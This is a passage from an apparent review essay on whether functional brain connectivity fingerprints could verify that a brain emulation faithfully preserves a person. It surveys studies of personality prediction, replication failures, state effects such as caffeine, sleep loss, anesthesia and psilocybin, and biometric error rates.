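Most studies of personality use the five-factor model, or Big Five, which describes people by their openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). Participants in the Human Connectome Project rated their agreement with 60 statements in a questionnaire.

Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018), in *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, tried to predict these scores in 884 of the participants. They first removed the effects of age, sex, fluid intelligence and other possible confounds. Because results can depend on the analysis, they tried three ways of cleaning the scans, two ways of aligning brains and dividing them into regions, and three prediction models. Openness was the only trait they could predict reliably.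 With the full hour of scanning and their best analysis, the correlation between predicted and real openness was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the reasoning test. Their predictions of the other four traits were not significantly better than chance.

Even for openness, Dubois and colleagues report that the predictions accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, less than the 5.8% obtained by squaring the correlation of 0.24. The two figures can differ because errors in the overall level and spread of the predictions don't affect the correlation.

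Cai, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Robust prediction of individual personality from brain functional connectome*, had more success with 810 participants from the same project, predicting every trait except extraversion with correlations of about 0.2. They measured connectivity with partial correlations, which remove the influence of other regions from each edge, and found that ordinary correlations gave poorer predictions. Some of their results were no longer significant when they controlled for age, sex, intelligence and head motion. Dubois and colleagues had controlled for most of these from the start, which may explain part of the disagreement.

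The two studies that agree on openness drew on the same project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Cross-cohort replicability and generalizability of connectivity-based psychometric prediction patterns* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) looked at openness in four separate groups of 715 to 931 people. The best correlations from whole-brain models were 0.18, 0.28, 0.04 and 0.20, so openness was somewhat predictable in three groups and hardly at all in the other.

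Wu and colleagues also examined which parts of the brain the predictions depended on. They built a separate model for each region and compared the resulting maps of accuracy between groups. For openness, the maps had little in common. For intelligence, the maps from three of the groups were moderately similar, and the two groups that had taken the same tests had the most similar maps. But the contributions of individual edges in the whole-brain models had very little similarity between groups, even for intelligence. This makes it hard to list the "openness edges" or "intelligence edges" that an emulation has to get right.

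### Failed replications

Earlier studies reported more specific links between personality and connectivity. If real, these links would be more useful for checking a copy. Tomeček, Androvičová and colleagues (2020), in *Personality reflection in the brain’s intrinsic functional architecture remains elusive*, repeated an influential study of 39 people with a new group of 84. In 180 analyses, they tested whether the connectivity of each of 18 small brain regions with the rest of the brain rose or fell with each of the five traits.

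The original study had found significant results in 106 of the 180 analyses, and Tomeček and colleagues found them in 74. Only 42 analyses were significant in both studies. If the two sets had nothing to do with each other, the expected number would be

180 × (106/180) × (74/180) = 43.6

So the studies agreed about as often as two random selections would. When Tomeček and colleagues switched to a stricter method, which compares the real results with those from randomly shuffled data, only six analyses were significant, fewer than the roughly nine they had expected by chance.

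*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues, 2026) retested nine links between network measures and extraversion or neuroticism that a 2013 study had reported in 71 people. None replicated. For example, the correlation between extraversion and how tightly the brain's network clusters was 0.35 in the original study and −0.12 in the new one. The original study accepted any result that would occur by chance less than once in 90 tests, but it ran about 900 tests on individual regions, so about ten false positives were likely.

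Both failures come from the same 84 people, so they are not independent. Jajcay and colleagues also used a different personality questionnaire from the original study, although its scores for extraversion and neuroticism correlate strongly with those from the older one. They calculated that a sample of 84 people had a 75 to 95 percent chance of detecting effects as large as the original study had reported. If the true correlation were only 0.2, a single test on 84 people with the usual 5 percent threshold would miss it more than half of the time. The replications are therefore good evidence against strong, specific links of the kind the original studies claimed, but they don't contradict the weak predictions from larger groups. Jajcay and colleagues also say that the link may be real but more subtle than the earlier study suggested.

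The Big Five also leave out a lot of what an emulated person's family would care about. Two people can have the same scores on all five traits and still disagree about religion, vote for opposing parties and love different people. Even a model that predicted all five traits perfectly would not show whether a copy had kept the original person's convictions.

Even with better data, trait prediction would be a poor way to find changes that questionnaires and tests miss, because the models are trained to reproduce their scores. Its main advantage would be that an emulation who wanted to make a good impression would find connectivity harder to fake than answers on a form.

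### Larger samples and longer scans

The best evidence on the size of these effects is *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022), which combined three large datasets totaling about 50,000 people. In 3,928 children with high-quality scans, the typical correlation between a single brain measure and a single psychological or demographic measure was 0.01, ignoring its sign. Only 1 percent of the correlations were stronger than 0.06, and the strongest that replicated in a separate group was 0.16.

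Small studies report much stronger correlations because weak ones cannot reach significance. With 25 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.40 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. If the true value is 0.06, a significant result must either overestimate it more than sixfold or have the wrong sign. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published figures are too high and later studies fail to reproduce them. Marek and colleagues estimated that, at sample sizes below 500, only about 5 percent of significant associations would replicate.

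Models that combine many edges did better. The strongest prediction was of crystallized intelligence, with a correlation of 0.39 in people not used to build the model. Models predicted cognitive test scores better than they predicted answers to mental health questionnaires. On average, the correlation dropped from 0.46 in the people used to build a model to 0.17 in new people.

Other researchers thought the call for thousands of participants was too sweeping. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) defends models that combine many brain measures. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that a study's design matters as well as its size. These researchers may be right, but the dispute is about how reliably an association can be found, and a correlation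 of 0.2 would still be little use for checking one person even if it replicated every time.

Longer scans can make the correlations somewhat stronger. Marek and colleagues put the reliability of connectivity at 0.39 in a dataset with six minutes of scanning per person, 0.48 in one with 20 minutes and 0.79 in one with an hour. (The datasets also differed in the participants' ages and the scanners, so length may not account for the whole difference.) Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation by a predictable amount:

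observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of connectivity × reliability of test)

If the true correlation between connectivity and personality is 0.25 and the personality test has a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlation would be about 0.15 with six minutes of scanning and 0.21 with an hour. Even if both were measured perfectly, it would be only 0.25. Many hours of scanning would make a person's fingerprint much more precise, but its relationship with personality would still be weak.

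A tester can compare an emulation with one person's reference scans without the thousands of participants that Marek and colleagues recommend. Marek and colleagues note that comparisons within a person often have larger effects. The tester does need the large samples to interpret a difference, for example to say that the emulation's edges have shifted in the direction of higher neuroticism.

### Brain foundation models

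A future tester might compare scans using a brain foundation model instead of a list of correlations. These models are large neural networks that learn from many people's functional MRI recordings. In a common form of training, software hides parts of a recording and adjusts the network until it can fill them in. The trained network then turns each new scan into a set of numbers meant to summarize it. In principle, this summary could include patterns that correlations between pairs of regions miss.

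Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, found that brain foundation models lose much of the information in ordinary connectivity. They predicted cognitive ability in 955 people from the Human Connectome Project and in 876 people from another dataset, who had watched a film in the scanner. Predictions from the ordinary list of edges had correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with real scores. Predictions from the foundation models that worked from the raw recordings reached at most 0.03 in the first dataset and 0.18 in the second. One model did worse with 650 million parameters than with 111 million.

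Marraffini and colleagues think the training is at fault. A network can fill in the gaps fairly well by learning the effects of heartbeat, breathing, head motion and scanner drift, and ignoring the small part of the signal that relates to ability. To see what was missing, they compared the real recordings with the reconstructions that one of the models produced. Correlations between pairs of regions survived in part, with errors of 29 to 47 percent. They also looked at co-skewness, a measure of how three regions vary together:

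co-skewness of regions i, j and k = average over time of z_i(t) × z_j(t) × z_k(t)

Here z is a region's signal, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in this measure were larger than the measure itself.

They conclude that the information about ability lies mainly in such three-way patterns. Results from their own method support this. It uses co-skewness to choose which combinations of regions to keep, then calculates ordinary connectivity from those, and it predicted ability better than the full list of edges did. But losing three-way patterns can't fully explain the models' failure, because the full list contains only pairwise correlations and still predicted ability far better than the models did. The models must have lost some of the relevant pairwise information too.

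The problem seems fixable. When Marraffini and colleagues trained one of the models further, with a penalty for distorting connectivity within those combinations of regions, its predictions became about as good as those from ordinary connectivity. A different foundation model, which takes the list of edges as input, had come close without this further training, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.50 for the edges alone.

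If a tester compared an emulation with its original using a model that discards differences in ability, the two could look alike even if the copying had damaged the person's reasoning. Similarly, a "digital twin" trained on recordings alone could reproduce most of the signal in someone's scans and still miss the part related to how well that person thinks. Before relying on any such model, the tester should check that its summaries of living people's scans predict those people's test scores at least as well as the plain list of edges does.

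## Whether the pattern changes when the person does

Checking an emulation requires a measure that changes when the person does. A measure can tell people apart or predict their test scores without this property. Ideally, someone's connectivity pattern would shift when their memories, character or values did, and only then. The check will give false alarms if the pattern often shifts in people who remain the same, and it will miss damage if people can change without a shift in the pattern. Measuring how often either happens requires scanning the same people before and after something changes them, which much of the research on fingerprints and disease does not do.

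### Patients and healthy people

Alzheimer's disease destroys memories and can alter a person's character, so it looks like a good test of whether the fingerprint changes when the person does. Stampacchia, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprints of brain disease*, studied 126 older people, some healthy, some with mild cognitive impairment and some with dementia, and identified every person correctly. This result may not mean that the fingerprint survives when much of the person is gone.

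The study can't show whether a patient's pattern still resembles the one from before the illness, because the researchers had no scans from that time. They used one scan per person and matched its first half to its second half, so their result means that a patient's pattern holds steady for a few minutes. The study also included only 17 people with dementia, six in one dataset and 11 in the other, and it isn't hard to pick the right person out of six.

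Stampacchia and colleagues also found that the most distinctive edges differed between the groups. In healthy people, many of these edges lay within networks such as the default mode network, regions that are most active when attention turns inward. In people with dementia, more ran between networks. The disease may therefore reorganize the fingerprint, but the groups consisted of different people, and estimates from six or 11 patients are noisy.

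Research on Parkinson's disease has the same limitation. *Patient-specific functional networks track early cognitive alterations and minor hallucinations* (Stampacchia, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 healthy people with 32 patients, 18 of whom had minor hallucinations, such as sensing that someone else is in the room. Identification was again perfect in every group, but it again relied on matching two halves of one scan. The most distinctive edges differed between patients with and without hallucinations. The paper also describes two earlier studies using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that neural currents produce. In one, patients were harder to tell apart than healthy people. In the other, patients remained easy to tell apart only when the analysis focused on the rhythmic part of the signal.

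*Brain connectivity fingerprinting as a predictive biomarker of art therapy outcomes* reports that fingerprint measures separated Parkinson's patients who responded to art therapy from those who didn't. But predicting who will respond is different from detecting that someone has changed.

Fraschini, Demuru and colleagues (2025) complain in *Connectome brain fingerprinting* that several recent studies use the word "fingerprinting" for comparisons between groups, without clear evidence that anyone can be identified. Their examples include the Alzheimer's study, which is a little unfair because it does report identification rates. But those rates don't measure change, and comparing patients with healthy people can't show how much the disease has changed any one patient's pattern.

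### Coffee, breakfast and a night without sleep

Some of the best evidence on false alarms comes from the psychologist Russell Poldrack, who had himself scanned repeatedly over 18 months. This produced 84 usable resting scans of ten minutes each. Poldrack, Laumann and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Long-term neural and physiological phenotyping of a single human*. On Tuesdays he had no food or caffeine before the scan because he gave blood right after it, while on Thursdays he had both.

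Poldrack was presumably the same person on Tuesdays and Thursdays, but his connectivity differed. On Tuesdays, it was stronger within the networks for bodily sensation and movement, attention, and vision. The movement network and one of the visual networks also merged into a large cluster that was absent on Thursdays. Food and caffeine always went together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

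*Caffeine-Induced Global Reductions in Resting-State BOLD Connectivity* reports that caffeine alone can lower connectivity in both MEG and functional MRI recordings. MEG does not depend on blood flow, so the effect must be partly neural. But caffeine also narrows blood vessels, which alters the BOLD signal even if neural activity doesn't change. An emulation given simulated caffeine would show only the neural part of the effect unless its builders had also modeled the vessels.

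Poldrack's connectivity changed most from session to session in the visual, movement and attention networks. Poldrack and colleagues point out that studies comparing different people find the least variation in the basic sensory and movement areas. A tester might therefore give less weight to edges in those areas, which would reduce false alarms without losing much of what makes the person distinctive. One man's data is weak support for this approach, though, and it would be easier to record what people had eaten and drunk before each reference scan.

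Lack of sleep has a larger effect. *The Effect of Sleep Deprivation on Brain Fingerprint Stability* (Ambrosanio, Troisi Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used MEG to record 23 young men at 9 a.m., at 9 p.m., and at 9 a.m. the next day after a night without sleep. Each man's morning and evening patterns were about as similar as patterns from two recordings made a minute apart, except in the slowest brain rhythms. After the sleepless night, each man's pattern was less like his earlier ones. Most of the men's patterns were still more like their own earlier ones than like the other men's on average.

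According to the paper, the men whose patterns had changed the most also reported the greatest increase in the effort mental tasks took, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.56. But the paper defines the change in effort as the first morning's score minus the second's, and with that definition a negative correlation would mean the opposite. The definition may just be a slip. The change in the men's patterns was not significantly related to their performance on the tasks or their reported sleepiness.

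### Under anesthesia

General anesthesia is a more extreme case. Luppi, Golkowski and colleagues (2025), in *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity*, scanned 15 volunteers awake, under the anesthetic sevoflurane, and after recovery. The average correlation between a person's waking and recovery scans was 0.60, and the researchers could match 14 of the 15 people. Between the waking and anesthetized scans, the average correlation was 0.37. Anesthetized people were also harder to tell apart, and the edges that best distinguished them when awake lost the most distinguishing power. The researchers found similar effects in 16 other people given a different anesthetic, propofol.

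The volunteers still had their memories and values when they woke up, so these were presumably stored in their brains throughout the experiment. The pattern therefore depends heavily on what the brain is doing during the scan, and it can shift a lot while everything the person has learned stays intact. An emulation in a slightly abnormal state, such as drowsiness, could fail the check even if the copying had been perfect. Repeating the scan in a different state would be sensible before concluding that the copy was damaged.

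### A large dose of psilocybin

Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, changes how people experience themselves and the world for about six hours. The most detailed study of its effect on connectivity is *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave healthy adults 25 milligrams and scanned each person about 18 times before, during and after. They also gave each person methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant with similar effects on heart rate. Six people completed enough scans for the analysis, and four returned for another dose of psilocybin six to 12 months later.

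The researchers measured how far a person's pattern had moved with the Euclidean distance between two lists of edges:

distance = √[ Σ_e (a_e − b_e)² ]

Here a_e and b_e are the values of edge e in the two scans. Unlike a correlation, this distance increases if all the edges weaken together. They then divided each distance by the typical distance between two ordinary scans of the same person on different days, so a value of 1 means normal day-to-day variation.

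| Compared with the person's ordinary scans | Distance |
|---|---|
| Another ordinary day | 1.00 |
| On methylphenidate | 1.10 |
| Doing a task | 1.22 |
| With a lot of head movement | 1.29 |
| On psilocybin | 3.52 |
| A different person | 3.53 |
| 1 to 21 days after psilocybin | 1.05 |

While psilocybin was active, people's patterns were as far from their own ordinary patterns as from a stranger's. Across all 16 drug sessions, the change accounted for 81 percent of the variation in scores on a questionnaire about mystical experiences. Some of that figure reflects the difference between the two drugs, because six of the sessions used methylphenidate. But the clearest case of the pattern and the person's state of mind changing together comes from a single psilocybin session. The person vomited half an hour after taking the drug, and the scans looked much like scans without it.

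An identification test might still have missed it. Suppose that the drug moves a person's pattern in a direction unrelated to the differences between people. Squared distances then add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem, and the distance from the drugged scan to a stranger's ordinary scan is

√(3.52² + 3.53² − 1²) = 4.9

The calculation subtracts 1² because both of the other distances already include day-to-day variation. The person's own ordinary scan is closer, at 3.52, so the method would identify the right person, and a tester who looked only at that result would not learn that anything had happened.

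Tolle, Farah and colleagues (2024), in *The unique neural signature of your trip*, found that people on psilocybin can be easier to tell apart than people on a placebo. They compared the two halves of each person's scan in 21 people on psilocybin and 25 on a placebo. Each person's connectivity pattern was about as steady over the scan in both groups, but the patterns differed more from person to person in the psilocybin group. The most distinctive edges also shifted from the frontoparietal network to the default mode network. Because the two groups contained different people, the study doesn't show how much psilocybin changed any one person's pattern, but it suggests that the drug affects each brain somewhat differently.

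The lasting effects in Siegel's study were much smaller. Over the three weeks after the dose, the average distance was 1.05, which is almost normal. The link between the default mode network and the front of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, fell from an average strength of 0.180 before the drug to 0.163 afterwards, and stayed lower for about three weeks. This result is less secure than the immediate effect because the researchers chose this part of the hippocampus after seeing that the drug had affected it strongly, and they did not correct for multiple tests. If this result is right, the whole-brain distance missed a lasting change in one connection.

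Siegel and colleagues had also planned to measure changes in personality, but dropped this because they had too few participants to detect any, so it is unclear whether the people changed after the drug wore off or only the connection did.

### Lasting changes in the person

Most research on personality and connectivity compares people with different personalities. *Associations between personality and whole‐brain functional connectivity at rest* (Simon, Varangis and Stern, 2020), for example, relates the personality scores of 365 adults to their resting connectivity. Few studies seem to measure changes in both personality and connectivity in the same people, and the closest examples again involve psychedelic drugs. These drugs can produce fairly large changes in personality. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports that, three months after treatment, depressed patients'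 openness had risen by about half a standard deviation and their neuroticism had fallen.

Barrett, Doss and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and brain function are altered up to one month*, came closest to the comparison a tester would want. They gave 12 healthy volunteers a high dose of psilocybin, and scanned them and measured their personality the day before and a month later, with an additional scan after a week. Conscientiousness rose, and so did absorption, the tendency to become immersed in experiences. The other four of the Big Five traits showed no significant change. After a standard correction for testing six traits, the rise in absorption (p = 0.005) would still be significant, but the rise in conscientiousness (p = 0.042) would not.

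Of 35,778 edges, 48 had changed significantly after a week and 47 after a month, about 0.13 percent in each case. The changes followed no recognizable pattern. A comparison of whole fingerprints would miss so small a change, as with the edges for fluid intelligence in the previous section.

It is also uncertain whether the drug caused these changes. Thirty-eight edges had strengthened after a week and 29 after a month, and seven edges were in both groups. If both groups had been drawn at random from the 695 edges that were clearly different from zero, the expected overlap would be only 38 × 29 / 695 = 1.6. But both comparisons used the same scan from before the drug, so an edge that happened to be weak that day would seem to have strengthened both times. There was also no control group to show how many edges would have changed without the drug.

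Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*. They gave 28 people who had never taken a psychedelic 1 milligram of psilocybin, too little to have noticeable effects, and then 25 milligrams a month later. They scanned everyone before the small dose and a month after each dose. The small dose changed neither well-being nor connectivity, as a tester would hope when nothing has happened to a person. A month after the large dose, people reported greater well-being and more psychological insight, and made fewer mistakes on a test of mental flexibility. But their connectivity within and between networks did not differ significantly from what it had been a month after the small dose.

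This looks like a change in the person that didn't show up in the scan, but there are other explanations. The resting scans lasted only eight minutes, which could easily be too short to detect a small change. People could also tell when they had received the large dose, so some of the improvement in well-being may reflect their expectations. Those whose brain networks became less separate did tend to report a greater increase in well-being, with a correlation of −0.40 between the change in separation and the change in well-being. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about −0.7.

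The researchers found a change in the fiber bundles that link the prefrontal cortex to deeper parts of the brain, but a different method of analyzing the same kind of data showed nothing significant.

The review *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics* describes a study of 20 people in which disorder in brain activity under LSD predicted a change in openness two weeks later. The prediction was based on brain activity during the drug's effects, so it doesn't show whether a later scan would have revealed the change in personality.

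### Training in compassion

The largest study to compare a change in character with a change in connectivity used mental training rather than drugs. Researchers in Germany gave adults three-month modules of training in attention, in compassion and other social emotions, and in understanding other people's points of view. Two groups did the last two modules in opposite orders, another did only the module on social emotions, and another had no training but took the same tests and scans. In total, 332 people took part. Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020) report in *Differential benefits of mental training types* that compassion, which is about as close to a value as anything in these studies, increased most after the module on social emotions.

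In *Functional and microstructural plasticity following social and interoceptive mental training*, Valk, Kanske and colleagues (2023) used the participants' brain scans to place 400 regions of the cortex in an abstract space, where regions with similar connectivity lay close together. They then measured each region's distance from the center. A region near the center is well integrated with the rest of the brain, and one near the edge is more specialized. Some regions moved after the training in attention and after the training in taking others' points of view. No region moved significantly in the 104 people with usable scans from before and after the training in social emotions.

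So compassion increased most after the training that left this measure of connectivity unchanged. That training did change an MRI measure of cortical tissue, probably by increasing myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibers. An emulation built from preserved tissue might therefore reproduce a change in character that a resting scan of the living person would not show.

However, Valk and colleagues also report that changes in brain function and tissue could together predict how much individuals changed in compassion. Their measure reduces each region to one number, which might have stayed the same even if some of the region's connections changed. They also found no overall effect of the training on this measure when they compared trained people with the untrained group, so even the positive results are somewhat tentative.

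### When the same change means opposite things

Even if connectivity changes when the person does, a tester could misread the change. In *Personalized Network Mapping Reveals State-Trait Dissociation of Frontoparietal Connectivity in Adolescent Depression*, Laca, Ojha and colleagues (2026) analyzed 181 scans of 38 depressed teenagers, who took part for more than a year on average. Teenagers with consistently stronger connectivity in the frontoparietal network had worse symptoms on average. But when a teenager's connectivity was stronger than usual for them, their symptoms tended to be milder.

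A tester who knew only the difference between people would interpret a rise in an emulation's frontoparietal connectivity as a sign of worsening depression, when it could mean the reverse. The models in the previous section that predict personality and ability are also trained on differences between people, so their predictions about change could be wrong in the same way. The effect also disappeared when the researchers used a standard atlas instead of a map of each teenager's own networks, which is another reason to collect enough reference scans to map the person's own brain.

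### Forty-four million neurons in one number

Some changes may be too small for a scan to detect, even in principle. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so an atlas of 360 regions puts an average of 44 million neurons in each. The fingerprint uses only the combined signal from each region. If the copying altered a small group of neurons that helped to store a childhood memory, the signal from the rest of the region would hide the change.

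Suppose that 10,000 neurons in one region change and now follow the activity of a distant region perfectly, while the rest of their own region is unrelated to it. They make up a share f = 0.00023 of their region. If their average signal fluctuates as strongly as that of the rest, the correlation between the two regions is

f / √[(1 − f)² + f²] = 0.0002

A complete change in those neurons' activity therefore moves the edge from zero to 0.0002. The random error in an edge from a 14-minute scan can be about 0.09. Reducing that error to 0.0002 by averaging would take about 200,000 such scans, or more than five years of continuous scanning. An emulation could run for that long, but the reference scans would still have to come from a living person.

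These numbers depend on the assumptions. If the altered neurons fire in step with one another, their average signal could fluctuate much more strongly than the region's. With fluctuations ten times as strong, the edge would be 0.002, still far too small to see. A small group of neurons could also have a large effect by controlling many others, as the cells that regulate sleep do. A change in such a group might well show up in a scan, but there is no reason to think that most memories or preferences work this way.

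Finer measures would help somewhat, such as the regional homogeneity that Larabi and colleagues tested, which compares single cubes of the image. Each cube covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so 10,000 altered neurons could make up a few percent of a cube if they sat close together. If they were scattered over a thousand cubes, each cube would contain about ten altered neurons.

### Changes that are silent at rest

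A resting scan also misses brain activity that occurs only in particular situations. Suppose an emulation has lost the original person's fear of dogs, or would accept a bribe that the person would have refused. The relevant neurons may do very little while the person lies in a scanner looking at a cross, so the two scans could match even if the emulation and the person would respond very differently to an actual dog or bribe.

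Poldrack also did several kinds of task in the scanner, including remembering faces, tracking moving dots and processing language. He and his colleagues measured which regions tended to respond together across 237 comparisons between task conditions. This task connectivity correlated at only 0.45 with his resting connectivity, so each accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Part of the difference comes from the method, because resting connectivity was calculated from moment-to-moment activity and task connectivity from average responses to different conditions. Still, a resting scan can't be a complete guide to how regions work together during a task.

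Two psilocybin studies may show changes that are easier to see with the right stimulus. Lyons and colleagues found little change at rest, but people's brains responded differently to pictures of fearful faces a month after the large dose than a month after the small one. However, a broader test that included all the faces and all three scans was not significant. Barrett and colleagues found that the amygdala, which responds strongly to emotional events, reacted less to faces a week after the drug. People often react less to pictures they have seen before, but that doesn't explain the drop very well, because the response was back to normal at the third scan, when the pictures were even more familiar. A different task with emotional faces, though, showed no change in the amygdala.

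Someone preparing for an upload could have reference scans taken while watching upsetting films, looking at pictures of family members, or deciding how much money to give away. The emulation would later do the same things. These scans would cover more of the person than resting scans do, but, as with behavioral testing, nobody could stage every situation.

### Would a change in values be widespread?

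One could reply that a change in values, unlike a change in a single memory, might alter connectivity nearly everywhere in the brain. Someone who stopped caring about other people might look at faces less, feel less when a friend cried, remember different parts of a conversation and make different plans, all of which involve many parts of the brain.

It is plausible that the pattern changes with some changes in the person. Depression affects sleep, attention, energy and mood, and in the study of teenagers, connectivity changed along with the severity of depression. Psilocybin alters a person's whole way of experiencing the world, and this can be very visible in a scan while it lasts. A copying fault that left an emulation permanently depressed or confused would have a fair chance of showing up too.

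But the effects of a widespread change can cancel out. If every neuron in a region of 44 million became slightly more or less active at random, the average would change by only about 1/6,700 of the typical change in one neuron (6,700 is roughly the square root of 44 million). To affect the region's signal, the changes would have to push activity in a common direction, and they may not, because learning often strengthens some synapses and weakens others. A widespread change might also have no effect on activity until the person faced a relevant choice.

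The compassion study comes closest to directly testing the reply, and it gives the reply little support. Three months of training made people more compassionate but did not detectably change the overall layout of their connectivity. However, this change was mild compared with losing one's faith or ceasing to love one's children, and a larger change in values might have been easier to detect.

Researchers could get better evidence without an emulation. The Stanford digital-twin project plans to scan the same people over five years, and its researchers could regularly ask participants and their families about the participants' values. In that time, some participants will probably change their politics, lose a parent or find religion. Researchers could then compare each person's scans from before and after, and use the participants whose lives had stayed much the same to estimate how much the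 scans would have changed anyway.

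## Deciding whether a match is close enough

Comparing an emulation's edges with a reference scan gives a number, such as a correlation of 0.58, and someone then has to decide whether that is high enough to pass. The high accuracies reported in studies of living people are little help with this decision, because nearly all of them measure how often a scan's closest match in a group is another scan of the same person, however close that match is.

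### Identification, verification and change detection

In identification, only the ranking matters, so a score of 0.58 for the correct person is a success even if the next person scores 0.57, but a failure if anyone scores 0.59. Verification compares the scan with only one person's, so it needs a threshold, which the tester sets based on how well different people's scans match. Change detection tests whether a person, or a copy, differs from an earlier state by more than normal variation. It also needs a threshold, but this one depends on how much the person's own scans differ from day to day.

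The usual worry is that an emulation of the right person is slightly inaccurate, which calls for change detection. Verification would be useful if a company had mixed up its files and run the wrong customer's emulation.

The Yale group's 93 to 94 percent and Byrge and Kennedy's near-perfect results from 40 edges are identification rates. *The individuality of single-frame functional brain connectivity* reports 100 percent, but for only ten people. Nobody can calculate the chance of noticing a changed copy from these rates, because the databases contained no changed copies.

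### Two kinds of error

Researchers in biometrics, the field that builds systems for recognizing faces and fingerprints, judge verification by how often it goes wrong. Fraschini and colleagues set out the standard terms. A genuine score comes from comparing two recordings of the same person, and an impostor score comes from comparing recordings of two different people. The system accepts every score above its threshold, so it can make two kinds of error:

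false accept rate = share of impostor scores above the threshold

false reject rate = share of genuine scores below the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same is called the equal error rate. It is 50 percent for guessing and zero for a perfect system.

Some EEG systems do very well by this standard. *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification* reports an equal error rate of about 1 percent. At a threshold that let in only one impostor in 1,000, the system still accepted 98 percent of genuine recordings. But in *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy* (2026), verification was hardest when the stored and new recordings came from different protocols with different stimuli.

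The impostors in all these studies are other people, but the impostor that matters for an emulation is an inaccurate copy of the right person. A false accept would pass a changed copy as faithful, and a false reject would reject a faithful one.

Fraschini and colleagues use the equal error rate to criticize differential identifiability, which is the average genuine score minus the average impostor score, times 100. They simulated 256 scenarios with different averages and spreads, requiring only that genuine scores be higher on average. Higher identifiability tended to go with a lower equal error rate (a correlation of −0.71), but identifiability varied widely among scenarios where that rate was zero. They found the same problem with a related measure, the number of standard deviations by which a person's match with themselves exceeds their matches with others. Its correlation with the equal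 error rate was −0.54.

For example, suppose that genuine scores average 0.60 in two groups. In the first group, impostor scores average 0.50 and both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 0.01. Differential identifiability is only 10, but the scores hardly ever overlap. In the second group, impostor scores average 0.40 and both standard deviations are 0.15. Differential identifiability is 20, but the equal error rate is about 25 percent.

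Fraschini and colleagues considered real scans superfluous to their point, so their simulations show that the measures can disagree but not how often they do in practice. Unlike differential identifiability, the equal error rate can't distinguish a narrow margin from a wide one once it reaches zero. A tester should probably look at the full spread of both kinds of score instead of relying on either summary.

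### Distinctive but anonymous

In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated 34 types of brain data on two scales from 1 to 5. One scale was for re-identification, which means attaching a name to the data. The other was for singling out, which here means telling one person's data from everyone else's, for example by recognizing the same person in two datasets without knowing who it is. Tables of BOLD connectivity got 2 for re-identification and 4 for singling out, so the panel classed them as "distinctive". The only data it classed as identifiable were unaltered structural scans of the head, because software can reconstruct the face from them and match it to photographs.

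These ratings are expert judgments, and only five people took part in the group discussion of connectivity. But the reasoning behind them is simple. Nobody can put a name to a pattern without a named pattern to compare it with, and Pernet and colleagues point out that "there are no databases of 'brain-prints'". People who leave reference scans under their own names would create such a database, so they would have more reason than most to worry about who can see it.

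Identifying someone also gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024), cited by Pernet and colleagues, reports results for structural scans with the face removed. Software picked the right person 9.6 percent of the time from 157 candidates, 0.8 percent from 6,500 and 0.03 percent from 865,000. The last figure is still about 260 times better than guessing, so a success rate can be far above chance and have no practical use.

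Like a high identification rate, a high rating for singling out doesn't show that connectivity is good at revealing change.

### Error rates from repeated scans

Researchers can estimate these error rates for functional MRI by scanning the same people repeatedly. In *The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative*, O'Connor, Potler and colleagues (2017) scanned 13 adults in 12 sessions over one or two months. Each session included ten minutes each of rest, abstract animation, film clips and a task in which people judged the direction of arrows. They used a fairly weak scanner in a mobile trailer. The researchers excluded three people from the analysis because they moved too much.

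Scans of the same person from different sessions correlated at 0.599 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.083. Scans of different people correlated at 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.065. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the two error rates are equal where the threshold lies the same number of standard deviations, z, below one average and above the other:

z = (0.599 − 0.445) / (0.083 + 0.065) = 1.04

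This gives a threshold of 0.445 + 1.04 × 0.065 = 0.51 and an equal error rate of about 15 percent. A tester who wanted to accept only 1 percent of strangers' scans would have to raise the threshold to about 0.60, and would then reject nearly half of the genuine scans.

So ten minutes of scanning is a mediocre way to verify identity. Under the same assumptions, a random stranger's scan would score higher than the person's own about 7 percent of the time. Comparing physical wiring works better. *Quantifying Differences and Similarities in Whole-Brain White Matter Architecture* used diffusion MRI and found no errors in 17,398 comparisons, of which 115 were between scans of the same person. It also fitted curves to the scores and estimated that the error rate in a much larger sample would be about 0.5 percent for scans six months or a year apart, and a few in a million or less for shorter intervals.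 Estimates like these depend heavily on the extremes of the distributions, where there is little data. So do strict thresholds for functional scans, and scores from ten people can't show whether the normal curve fits well at the extremes.

### When the impostor is an altered copy

Now suppose the impostor is a slightly altered copy of the right person. A faithful copy would score 0.599 on average, as the person's own repeat scans do. The altered copy would score 0.58, an invented figure that is about an eighth of the way from the person's own average to a stranger's.

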